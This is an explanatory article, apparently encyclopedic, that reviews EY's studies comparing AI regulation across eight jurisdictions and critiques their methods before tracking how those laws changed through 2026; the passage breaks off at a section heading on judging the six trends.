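# EY's reports comparing AI regulation around the world

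## Why an accounting firm compares AI laws, and its first two studies

EY (Ernst & Young) is one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms. Since 2020 it has published several studies of how governments approach artificial intelligence. The first two were a 2020 survey of policymakers and companies and a 2022 review of methods for assessing AI risk. Both informed its best-known report, *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) global regulatory landscape* (2023), which compares eight jurisdictions: Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. EY published a revised edition in 2024 and a study of AI audits and similar checks in 2025.

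EY is a network of legally separate firms that sell audits and other assurance, tax advice, consulting and help with transactions in more than 150 countries and territories, according to EY (2025). The company at the centre, Ernst & Young Global Limited, serves no clients itself. Many of the network's clients work across borders, and one AI product can bring them under several laws at once. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company whose AI systems people in the EU use, wherever the company is based. By January 2025, policymakers in nearly 70 countries had introduced over a thousand AI policy initiatives, according to a report from ACCA, a professional body for accountants. A bank with branches in thirty countries will want to know which duties recur across them and which are local, without having to research each country separately.

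### The ideas behind the comparison

A risk-based approach places heavier obligations on AI systems that could do more harm. The AI Act is the usual example, and EY's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) global regulatory landscape* (2024) sets out its tiers. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Most of its obligations fall on high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. The makers of these systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. Minimal-risk systems face few requirements beyond an initial risk assessment and, in some cases, transparency. EY sees the approach as attractive because it lets regulators step in early while keeping the cost of compliance in proportion to the possible damage.

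Horizontal rules, which EY calls "sector-agnostic", apply to AI in every industry, while sectoral rules apply to one industry or use. Singapore has both, though as guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework addresses private organisations in general, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore has principles for banks and other financial firms.

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test new products under supervision, with rules limited in time or scope. For example, a lender might try a new credit algorithm on a few hundred customers while the regulator watches the results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the sandbox for financial technology, and by EY's count about 40 jurisdictions had copied it by 2023.

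Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules on it are weakest. If the maker of a hiring tool found one country's mandatory bias tests too expensive, for example, it could build and run the tool in a country without them and sell it to employers elsewhere. Software is easier to move than a factory, and EY considers regulatory arbitrage a particularly significant risk for AI for roughly that reason.

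EY's remedy is interoperability, which means making rules in different places compatible enough that complying with one helps a firm comply with another. If Canadian and European regulators wanted the same facts in a risk assessment, the maker of the hiring tool could write one document for both. EY argues that interoperability would lower companies' costs, reduce regulatory arbitrage, and give customers of a global service protection they can recognise wherever they live. The lower costs matter most directly to EY's clients. Interoperability alone does not guarantee the other two benefits, because two lax regimes can be compatible, so EY adds that the shared baseline has to be effective.

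The nearest thing to such a baseline is the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, adopted them in May 2019. They are not binding. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, China's among them, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. There are five:

- AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
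- AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its outcomes.
- AI systems should work in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their lifetimes, and those responsible should keep assessing the risks.
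- The organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for their proper functioning.

The principles come with five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build digital infrastructure and data-sharing systems, create policies that support the use of trustworthy AI, train workers, and cooperate across borders. None of this includes a threshold, a penalty or a deadline. A government can follow the principles by passing a law or by publishing guidance, so a policy that EY calls "consistent" with them may not be legally binding.

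### The 2020 survey of policymakers and companies

The first study in EY's series, *Bridging AI's trust gaps* (2020), compared policymakers with companies rather than comparing laws. It reports a web survey that EY ran in late 2019 and early 2020 with The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The survey received complete answers from 71 policymakers and 284 companies in 55 countries. EY uses "policymakers" broadly, to include legislators, regulators and other policy experts who influence policymaking, and gives no breakdown.

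The questionnaire covered 12 use cases, from self-driving cars to algorithmic recruiting, and 11 ethical principles, such as explainability, accountability and human autonomy. EY had begun with 14 use cases but dropped delivery drones and the tracking of employees' productivity because they drew too few answers. For each use case they knew about, respondents ranked the five principles they thought most important. EY gave five points to the top choice, four to the next and so on down to one, then averaged the points across each group.

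Each respondent divided 15 points among 11 principles, so a group with no shared preference would give each principle an average of about 1.4. On facial recognition for check-ins at airports, hotels and banks, the companies' averages were close to that, ranging from 1.02 to 1.88. The policymakers gave fairness and privacy just over 3 points each and every other principle less than 2. On voice assistants in the home, policymakers gave privacy an average of 4.04 out of a possible 5, while companies gave no principle more than 1.91.

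EY concluded that policymakers had reached a consensus and companies had not. That may be right, but the companies' even spread of answers across the principles could have other explanations. The company respondents came from different industries, so strong but opposite preferences could cancel out in the average. EY also showed the principles in random order, so people who answered without much thought would have spread their points evenly too.

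The main finding about priorities was that companies favoured privacy and security, while policymakers gave more weight to fairness and other newer concerns. Companies put privacy first in seven of the 12 use cases and policymakers in only two. But policymakers placed it second or third in nine more, so it made their top three 11 times, against 10 for the companies. Both groups therefore treated privacy as important but differed on whether it came first. The gap was wider on "safety and security", which companies had in their top three in 10 use cases, more than twice as often as policymakers. EY itself pointed to a flaw in that label's wording, which mentioned cybersecurity and may have drawn companies towards a subject they already knew.

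In its press release, EY (2020) named fairness, innovation, data access and privacy as the areas where companies and policymakers differed most. EY's article on the results, *How can building trust in AI accelerate your transformation*, reports that companies ranked innovation higher than policymakers did in all 12 use cases. The definition probably contributed to this gap too, because the survey's "innovation" principle included the view that regulators should not hinder innovation, which regulators are unlikely to rank first.

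EY attributes the overall pattern to companies focusing on what the law already covers, mainly the EU's 2018 data protection regulation, and having a narrower set of people to please. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not test it.

The questions about regulation itself brought out much larger differences.

| Statement | Companies agreeing | Policymakers agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation is better than government regulation of AI | 59% | 24% |
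| Companies invest in ethical AI even if it reduces profits | 59% | 21% |
| Companies use AI to benefit consumers and society | 72% | 44% |
| Regulators understand the complexities of AI and of business | 69% | 11% |
| AI cannot be regulated, since algorithms constantly evolve | 49% | 8% |

Of the companies asked, 38% expected the private sector to lead a multi-stakeholder framework for governing AI (one in which governments, firms and others all take part), compared with only 6% of policymakers. Two-thirds of the policymakers expected an intergovernmental organisation to lead.

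EY took the last two rows of the table as a sign that policymakers lacked technical and business knowledge. That is a fair reading of the fourth row, where policymakers admitted that regulators lacked such knowledge. The fifth row is weaker evidence, because someone can know that algorithms change and still think a law can govern them, as laws govern other things that change. EY conceded that assessing technical skill was not a major aim of the survey and that it was inferring a lot from a few questions. In response to the mutual distrust, EY suggested that independent third parties could vouch for AI systems with something like a "Fairtrade" label, a kind of assurance that EY itself sells.

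EY asked companies and policymakers how much countries would vary in developing and implementing ethical principles for AI, a question that bears directly on its later comparisons of law. It offered three answers. Most companies (55%) expected one set of universal principles that most countries would agree to, while most policymakers (61%) expected one set of universal standards that countries would implement differently. No more than about a fifth of policymakers chose either of the other answers. EY warned that a company that plans for uniform rules will be unprepared for rules that differ between countries.

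The answers overlap, though, because countries can agree on principles and still implement them differently. The OECD Principles had already been adopted when the survey went out, so a well-informed respondent could have defended either choice. Still, the responses show that the people closer to lawmaking gave more weight to implementation. Their answer also better described what EY found in 2023, when all eight jurisdictions had committed to the OECD Principles but their approaches ranged from voluntary guidance to mandatory rules.

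These conclusions rest on responses from 71 policymakers and 284 companies. If EY had drawn the policymakers at random, the 61% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The rankings are based on fewer people, since an average use case had 25 policymakers (20 for self-driving cars) and 92 companies. With 25 respondents, the margin on a percentage is around 20 points, too wide to separate a second-placed principle from a third. A gap like 38% against 6% is too large for sampling error to explain, even though 6% of 71 is about four people.

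The sample was not random, however, and a margin of error doesn't correct for that. Both groups screened themselves for knowledge of AI and its ethical risks, so the results describe people already interested in the subject. With 355 respondents spread over 55 countries, the results also can't support conclusions about any one country. The survey is decent evidence that AI-minded policy experts and companies distrusted each other's judgement just before the pandemic. It is weaker as a forecast of law, because it only records opinions. EY later softened its account of the results. In 2020 it called companies "misaligned" with policymakers, but in its 2023 report it described the two as broadly aligned on the principles and divided over how to rank them.

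### The survey of risk assessment methods

If obligations depend on risk, someone has to assess how risky each AI system is. EY's second study, *A survey of artificial intelligence risk assessment methodologies*, written with the research company Trilateral Research, covered ways to do this. The catalogue of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, gives its publication date as 27 January 2022.

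Other publication dates also appear, including two from EY. The 2023 report gives 2021 in its text and December 2022 in an endnote, and the 2024 edition repeats 2021. January 2022 is the better date, because the endnote links to a file in a January 2022 folder on Trilateral's website, which rules out first publication the following December. The endnote may be a mistake for December 2021, when the authors may have finished the text. That would explain both of EY's dates, but this is a guess.

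In their abstract, EY and Trilateral Research describe the survey as a commissioned report meant to tell policymakers about noteworthy approaches to AI risk assessment and to inform rulemaking on the subject. They do not say who commissioned it. EY is the most likely candidate because it later cited the work as its own report. The survey covers laws and regulations, the work of international bodies, technical standards, industry methods, and proposals from academics and civil society.

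Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)*, called EY's survey comprehensive in its categories but lacking in detailed, systematic analysis of the more concrete methods. Some severity was to be expected, since they had a rival study to justify, but their results show what a closer reading can add. Of the 16 published frameworks for assessing AI risk that they examined, nine of them from government bodies, only half specified the procedure for carrying out an assessment. None detailed the resources each step would need. A survey like EY's is useful for learning which methods exist, but a company that has to carry out an assessment needs the more detailed kind of study. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, covered much of the same ground, including laws, and still reported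 gaps in the methods.

In 2023, EY restated an earlier finding that leading practice is to classify AI as high, medium or low risk by its application, not by the features of the technology alone. The same language software can sort a company's incoming mail, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, or screen claims for welfare benefits, where a mistake can leave a family without an income. EY lists criteria that capture this difference: whether the use affects people's fundamental rights, including their health and safety, how many people it affects, and whether a human alternative is available.

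Classifying by application works when someone knows the application in advance. The survey came out ten months before ChatGPT, and general-purpose models like it have no single use to classify. The EU's negotiators faced this problem with the AI Act. Their December 2023 agreement kept the tiers based on use and added separate requirements for general-purpose systems that could pose "systemic risks", however buyers use them.

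## The 2023 report: eight jurisdictions and five trends

In September 2023 EY turned from methods of assessing risk to comparing AI policy in eight jurisdictions. It identified five trends that it thought the jurisdictions shared, and recommended them to governments still writing their rules. The report covers all five trends in four pages, so the evidence for each is brief.

### How EY chose its material

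EY chose the eight for their legislative and regulatory activity on AI and for their market reach. It set no threshold for either and didn't name any jurisdictions that narrowly missed selection. *Global trends in Artificial Intelligence regulation* (Moura Gomes, 2023), published three months earlier, covered the same eight plus Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa. Of these four, Brazil's omission is the hardest to justify by EY's own criteria. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and its first AI bill dates from 2019, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws from a project supported by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. EY's trends describe China and a group of rich jurisdictions. They leave out Latin America, Africa and India, so they are less global than the report's title suggests.

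EY drew the policies from the OECD's AI policy observatory, a public database of national strategies, policies and laws. The report's appendix has 56 entries for the eight jurisdictions, from four each for Canada and Japan to ten each for the EU and the UK. They range from binding law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to a British initiative on data trusts.

Readers can look up these entries, but they can't check how EY derived the trends from them, because EY published no coding scheme (written rules for turning a document into a finding). Such a scheme would state, for instance, what a policy must contain to count as "risk-based". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a codebook that sorts instruments into tiers such as hard law, soft law and non-binding, and uses a separate field to distinguish laws from proposals.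 EY's website describes its aim as a "snapshot" of a changing landscape, which busy executives can use without a codebook. But EY also claimed that eight governments were doing the same five things, and it needed some rule for deciding whether they were.

### The evidence for each trend

EY found that AI rules and guidance in all eight jurisdictions were consistent with the OECD AI Principles. Planned laws in the EU and Canada would require companies to manage the risks and data of AI used in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure, in line with the principles on safety and accountability. The UK, Japan and Singapore were building on the principles through guidance to industry. For the US, EY cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from 2022, and federal requests for comment on AI audits and national priorities.

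EY's evidence that China fits this trend is weak. EY wrote that all eight jurisdictions had "committed" to the OECD principles, but the only evidence it gave for China was the G20 endorsement. The endorsement is evidence of what China's leaders signed, but not of what Chinese rules contain. One of the principles calls for respect for human rights and democratic values. EY did not test the trend against that principle, although *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes China's AI laws as focused on national security and control of online information.

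EY wrote that all eight jurisdictions were taking a **risk-based approach**, by means ranging from voluntary guidance to mandatory rules. Its main examples were the EU's AI Act and Canada's AI and Data Act, which were both still bills. From the US, it cited the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's four functions are "govern" (build a culture of risk management), "map" (identify the context and its risks), "measure" (assess and track those risks) and "manage" (rank the risks and act on them). EY also cited an April 2023 call for risk-based rules by the digital ministers of the G7, which includes Japan and the UK. It gave no evidence of a risk-based approach in China, Korea or Singapore.

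The chart accompanying this trend places the eight jurisdictions on two axes, one running from less to more legislation and regulation, the other from less to more guidelines. EY gave no scale or scoring rule. It introduced the chart as showing a regulatory "vs." a guidelines approach, but a jurisdiction can have plenty of both. The positions also depend on whether bills count. In September 2023 the EU and Canada had only proposed their AI acts, while China's rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022. If only AI-specific law in force counted, China would rank above both. The chart also can't show whether the rules vary with risk, because it covers only their legal form.

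**Jurisdictions were adding sectoral rules to horizontal ones.** EY reasoned that some industries pose their own dangers. Self-driving cars can hit people, and a bank's model can discriminate against borrowers or endanger the bank. As evidence, EY gave a horizontal and a sectoral example for each jurisdiction, with two horizontal examples for China.

| Jurisdiction | Horizontal policy | Sectoral policy |
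|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI and Data Act (bill) | Directive on automated decisions in the public sector |
| China | Ethical norms for AI; draft measures on generative AI | Rules on recommendation algorithms in internet services |
| EU | AI Act (bill) | Revision of the machinery directive |
| Japan | Governance guidelines for applying AI principles | Guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety |
| Korea | Strategy for trustworthy AI | Smart City Act |
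| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework | Principles for AI in finance |
| UK | Roadmap to an AI assurance ecosystem | Draft guidance on monitoring workers |
| US | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Action plan on AI in medical devices |

This is the best-supported of the five trends, since EY had a horizontal and a sectoral example for every jurisdiction. EY described the horizontal rules as a baseline of fundamental safeguards that sectoral rules add to, but in 2023 none of the horizontal policies in the table was binding law in force. They were bills, a draft, ethical norms, guidelines and strategies. The binding instruments, such as China's algorithm rules and Korea's Smart City Act, are all in the sectoral column.

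**Links to other areas of law.** EY argued that AI rulemaking was prompting new policies, or new readings of old ones, on data, cybersecurity and online content. Most of its examples are European. The Data Act covers access to the data that AI needs, the Digital Services Act covers the use of AI to distribute online content, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers cyber threats, including AI-powered ones. A Korean government plan would help start-ups get data that a few large companies controlled. Four US federal agencies issued a joint statement on enforcement against discrimination by automated systems.

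The American statement fits the claim well, but the GDPR, another of EY's examples, is a poor fit because it dates from 2016, five years before the EU proposed its AI Act. New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools would be better evidence for sectoral rules. EY's summary of this trend also mentions intellectual property, but its fuller account gives no example.

In its summary, EY wrote that "many" of the jurisdictions were using regulatory sandboxes, but it gave AI examples only from the EU, Singapore and the UK. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority was testing AI in financial technology, and the UK's data protection regulator was testing privacy in AI. Within the EU, Spain, Sweden and Germany were still setting up their sandboxes. Singapore's example was AI Verify, a tool for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is. AI Verify fits EY's own definition of a sandbox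 poorly, because Singapore had no general AI law to relax for firms that used the tool.

EY credited sandboxes with better-targeted regulation, more venture capital and stronger competition, but cited no study for these claims. There was some evidence in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, which covered the first two rounds of the regulator's sandbox, when it supported 50 firms from 146 applications. The FCA saw early signs that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of bringing ideas to market and helped innovators raise money. But these were financial products, and the FCA was evaluating its own scheme.

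### A lending model in Singapore

EY used Singapore to show how horizontal and sectoral guidance fit together. Suppose a bank there builds a model to decide who gets a personal loan. It can start with the Model AI Governance Framework, which the Personal Data Protection Commission wrote for private organisations in any industry. The bank might use the framework to decide who is responsible for the model and when an employee should review a refusal.

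The bank then turns to the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, issued in 2018. For a loan model, fairness could mean checking whether it rejects one group of applicants more often than another with similar finances. Transparency could mean telling rejected applicants which facts counted against them. The bank can check the model using Veritas, the regulator's initiative to help financial institutions evaluate their AI systems against FEAT.

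None of these documents requires the bank to take these steps. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) classes Singapore's governance tools as nonbinding. The bank still has a good reason to follow FEAT, because the authority that wrote the principles also supervises the bank, but skipping a step carries no penalty of its own. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted, the same model would count as high-risk. *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a UNESCO brief for legislators, notes that companies that breach their obligations can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EY's term "risk-based" covers both Singapore's nonbinding guidance and the EU's legally enforceable rules.

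### What could have contradicted "risk-based"

Such a broad label is informative only if a government could fail to qualify for it. EY did not say what would disqualify one, but it defined risk-based approaches as those that assign compliance obligations according to a system's intended use and risk profile. A law that put the same duties on every system would not meet this definition, nor would guidance that assigns no obligations. EY's main American example, NIST's framework, therefore would not meet it either, because it helps organisations manage their own risks without requiring anything of them.

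EY's sources also included rules that others would classify differently. Gutiérrez sorts AI laws and bills into nine approaches, only one of which is risk-based. He uses the UK's 2023 white paper (a formal statement of government policy) as an example of a principles-based approach. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are his example of a rights-based approach, because they apply whatever the level of risk. That reasoning is slightly too strong, since the GDPR right he quotes covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which roughly filters for risk. He also stresses that the approaches overlap, so British policy could be both principles-based and risk-based. This supports EY's case, but if almost any AI policy pays some attention to risk, finding such attention in eight jurisdictions is not very informative.

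*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), published six months before EY's report, covered many of the same governments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It described a divide between the EU, whose horizontal law Canada, Brazil and South Korea were imitating, and the US, the UK and possibly China, which preferred to adapt existing law to each context.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The British white paper proposed to regulate "based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications", which is one way of responding to risk. EY examined whether governments take risk into account, and the other paper examined whether they do so through one law or many. A company needs to know both, and the number of laws and regulators it must deal with depends on the second.

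EY did not explain why it defined the term so broadly, but its foreword suggests it did so to help governments write compatible rules and help companies prepare for them. A strict definition would have excluded Singapore's guidance and the NIST framework, leaving less common ground. A company designing one internal process for several countries also benefits from knowing that officials in most of them will ask how risky each system is. EY acknowledged that the measures ranged from voluntary to mandatory. Still, the broad definition is more useful to a compliance department than to a rejected loan applicant, who would want to know whether anyone can make the bank reconsider.

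### What a stricter comparison measures

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* aims to compare only binding instruments, because people who mistake voluntary guidance for law may think they have protections they lack. The research team interviewed experts, coded each text against eleven metrics and met regularly to settle disagreements. The metrics include whether a law has passed, whom it covers, who enforces it, what the penalties are, and whether it targets a technology or its applications.

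EY grouped Canada and the United States together as "risk-based", but they differed on enforcement. Canada's bill would have created a commissioner who could demand records, order audits and suspend dangerous systems. The US AI Safety Institute, which worked with NIST's framework, could not impose binding requirements on AI companies.

AI rules can also be compared by timing. Ex ante rules apply before a system reaches the public, and ex post rules after it has done harm. China requires developers of generative AI to register their models and carry out security assessments before release, while the US has traditionally relied on lawsuits and consumer protection afterwards. People wrongly rejected by a lending model may struggle under an ex post regime because they have to show that an opaque system caused their loss.

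Leaving out nonbinding policy has drawbacks too. The team had to exclude the UK, Japan and Singapore, whose approaches EY could at least describe. Three of the five instruments the team treated as binding were also not in force. The Canadian and Brazilian ones were still bills, and President Trump had revoked the American one, an executive order, in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues chose a middle way in their framework, which covers India and all of EY's jurisdictions except Canada. They include voluntary guidance but record legal force separately, tie each score to a particular provision and state a cutoff date. EY could have done a simple version of this in 2023 by adding a column for legal status to its table of policies.

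### The advice to policymakers

EY called its five trends "sound approaches" for balancing trust in AI with innovation, and offered them to governments in the early stages of making rules. EY had shown that governments were adopting these approaches, but it was too early to tell whether they worked for AI, because the EU and Canada had not yet passed the laws that EY relied on most.

EY's most useful suggestion was that policymakers make clear whether they mean to regulate a technology, such as facial recognition, or a use, such as hiring. A law on facial recognition could cover both a phone that unlocks for its owner and a camera that picks faces out of a crowd. A law on hiring tools would apply to software that ranks CVs, whatever technology it used. EY argued that without this clarity, companies cannot tell which of their systems a law covers. It accepted that a government might want to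 regulate both technologies and uses. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* later recommended combining the two approaches, on the grounds that some dangers come from powerful models themselves and others from sensitive uses.

EY also asked governments to consider whether they had the expertise to write and enforce their rules, and whether companies had the expertise to follow them. It urged governments to think about suppliers too, because many companies buy their AI. If our Singaporean bank had bought its lending model, someone would have to decide whether the bank or the seller must test it. The EU addressed this by giving separate duties to providers, importers, distributors and users. NIST offered buyers a voluntary playbook.

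EY based its case for interoperability on cost, regulatory arbitrage and consumer protection, but the mix of law and guidance it found complicates that case. A bank can save money by reusing its Singaporean paperwork in Europe even though only the European rules are binding. But a developer can still avoid binding rules by moving to a place with voluntary ones, even if the two sets of documents look similar. EY did not say whether voluntary guidance could provide the effective baseline it wanted, and it advised taking part in multilateral processes to reach that baseline.

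### Errors and omissions at publication

Some of EY's material was already out of date in September 2023. For China, it listed the April 2023 draft of the measures on generative AI, although the authorities had released the final version on 13 July and it had taken effect on 15 August. According to the law firm Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023), the final text dropped a restriction on profiling users and a requirement to verify their real identities.

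In the 2024 edition, EY added the final measures but kept the draft. It listed the draft as horizontal policy and the final version as sectoral, even though they are successive versions of the same rules. A published coding scheme would have made that mistake easier to notice.

For the UK, EY cited an older government paper from July 2022, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), in which the minister responsible offered "emerging thinking" ahead of a white paper. The government presented the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), to Parliament on 29 March 2023. By then it had revised its cross-sectoral principles, as it explained in its consultation on the proposals, *AI regulation* (2023). The appendix lists only the earlier paper, but EY's general description of the UK as a country that preferred guidance to new legislation was still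 right.

EY's report also has two gaps in its coverage of legislation. Its appendix lists Canada's Digital Charter Implementation Act of 2020 instead of the AI and Data Act, which came two years later, although EY's notes link to the right bill. For Korea, EY listed strategies, guidelines and the Smart City Act but no AI bill, although *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* had reported in March that Korea was preparing a law on the EU's model. The Korean omission matters more because it made Korea look further from binding horizontal rules than it was.

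The remaining errors are minor. One Chinese entry has the title of an opinion on the ethics of science and technology but links to a document on the governance of algorithms. EY also dated the British financial sandbox to 2014, but the FCA proposed it in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016. EY may have been thinking of Project Innovate, the wider programme to which the sandbox belongs. Project Innovate began in 2014, according to the FCA's press release *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms on the second anniversary* (2016). The 2024 edition repeats the wrong date.

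## The 2024 edition and what happened to its six trends

EY revised the report within months. The 2024 edition still describes the EU's AI Act as a political agreement, so EY probably finished the text before the European Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March 2024. The new edition kept the eight jurisdictions and the five original trends, and added a sixth trend of growing momentum for international collaboration on "frontier models", the most powerful AI systems.

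### What EY added

Most of the new evidence for the sixth trend comes from one week. On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries and the EU agreed on guiding principles for organisations that develop or use AI, and on a voluntary code of conduct for developers. On 1 and 2 November, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised an urgent need to work together to understand and manage AI's risks, and the UK promised a "State of the Science" report on frontier models. EY also listed longer-running work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and UN agencies, though most of it concerned AI in general.

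President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day as the G7 agreement. The order directed NIST, the US standards agency, to develop standards for safe AI, and the White House budget office to write guidance on the government's purchases of AI. EY described both instructions and found the order's eight guiding principles closely aligned with the OECD's. But EY left out the order's strictest provision and the one most like a regulation, a requirement that companies training the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

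EY could now describe an agreed deal on the AI Act. It listed quality management, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale among the duties for high-risk systems, and warned that later rules for healthcare, finance, cars and aviation might add more. EY divided the Act into three tiers (prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk). Many summaries give four, because they separate systems that only have to be transparent, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. EY put these in the minimal tier.

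The edition also advised companies to work out where they stand in the AI value chain, the line of firms from a system's developer to its final user. They should then establish which duties come with that position and who in the company will meet them. Under the AI Act, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has the lighter duties of a user, but it can take on the duties of the maker, or "provider", if it puts its own name on the tool or modifies it substantially. The advice was sound because a company that has never trained a model could become a provider in this way without noticing.

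### The law in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and in 2026 the EU moved several of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the first set of amendments to the Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

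| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses; duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; labelling deadline for generative systems already on the market |
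| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

A European bank's model for approving personal loans is therefore classified as high-risk, but the bank will not have to meet the high-risk requirements for another year.

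Canada's AI and Data Act never became law because the larger bill containing it, C-27, died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) attributes the lack of a successor partly to industry criticism that the act might prove stricter than the EU's, and partly to the government's preference for several narrower bills. The Canadian bill listed in EY's 2024 appendix, the Digital Charter Implementation Act of 2020, had already died in 2021, according to DLA Piper.

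The government introduced the narrower bills in June 2026, days after launching a national AI strategy (Government of Canada, 2026). Bill C-34, on online safety, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for users in crisis, The Canadian Press reported in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Bill C-36, on privacy, would require more openness about automated decisions, with penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Government of Canada backgrounder, 2026). The disclosure duty covers systems that could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on a person, wording close to that of the EU's data protection law. C-36 contains no equivalent of the risk assessments that the AI and Data Act would have required for high-impact systems.

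EY listed no AI bill for Korea in 2023, but the country now has the law closest to the EU's. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into three tracks. Generative and high-impact systems must be transparent, frontier models must meet safety requirements, and companies with high-impact systems in sensitive fields have wider governance duties. Enforcement has barely begun. The science ministry favours "minimum regulation", according to the US government's International Trade Administration, and is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year unless a system causes serious harm, such as a death. Officials may extend that period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

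Amendments in force since 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. They also provide support for people whom AI might leave behind. The newspaper 이데일리 (Edaily) reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) that companies were still complaining about the criteria for "high-impact" AI. EY had warned governments about this kind of uncertainty.

Japan moved from guidelines to a law without adding penalties. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in the official Japanese Law Translation, treats AI as a foundation for the country's economic and social development. The OECD's entry on the act (2026) describes its purpose as promoting AI rather than imposing strict regulation. If a company breaches its obligations under the law, the government can issue guidance or advice and may publish the company's name, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation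 in Japan*. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, which followed in December 2025, sets the goal of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

China has no single AI law, but it has a good deal of binding regulation. It has rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and since September 2025 it has also required labels on AI-generated content. Some of the heavier duties depend on a service's influence. For example, a generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment.

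Singapore has continued to rely on guidance and has extended it to new technology. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, for systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance which of its actions need a person's approval. If a company lets an agent issue refunds, for example, it might cap the amount and have an employee approve anything larger. The framework is voluntary, like the one EY described in 2023.

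In the UK, the Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has since delayed the bill. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions. Britain's regulators otherwise apply existing law to AI in their own fields, much as EY described.

The United States has changed course most sharply. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office in January 2025, ending its requirement to report safety tests. NIST's voluntary risk framework remained in place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, but in December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have legislated anyway. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers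 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In a July 2026 comparison of 14 jurisdictions, Cullen International, a research company that tracks regulation, found that four had adopted or proposed comprehensive AI laws, five imposed binding duties through amended laws or secondary rules, and four relied on voluntary schemes alone. The US was in a category of its own, with no comprehensive federal law, a federal government that actively discouraged state rules, and several states that legislated anyway. The EU is in the first group, China in the second and Singapore in the third. Together with the US, they make up half of EY's jurisdictions, and each is in a different category.

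Cullen International's December 2025 edition counted three jurisdictions that had adopted a comprehensive law. The July count of four includes proposals, so comparing the two does not show that comprehensive laws are spreading.

### Judging the six trends

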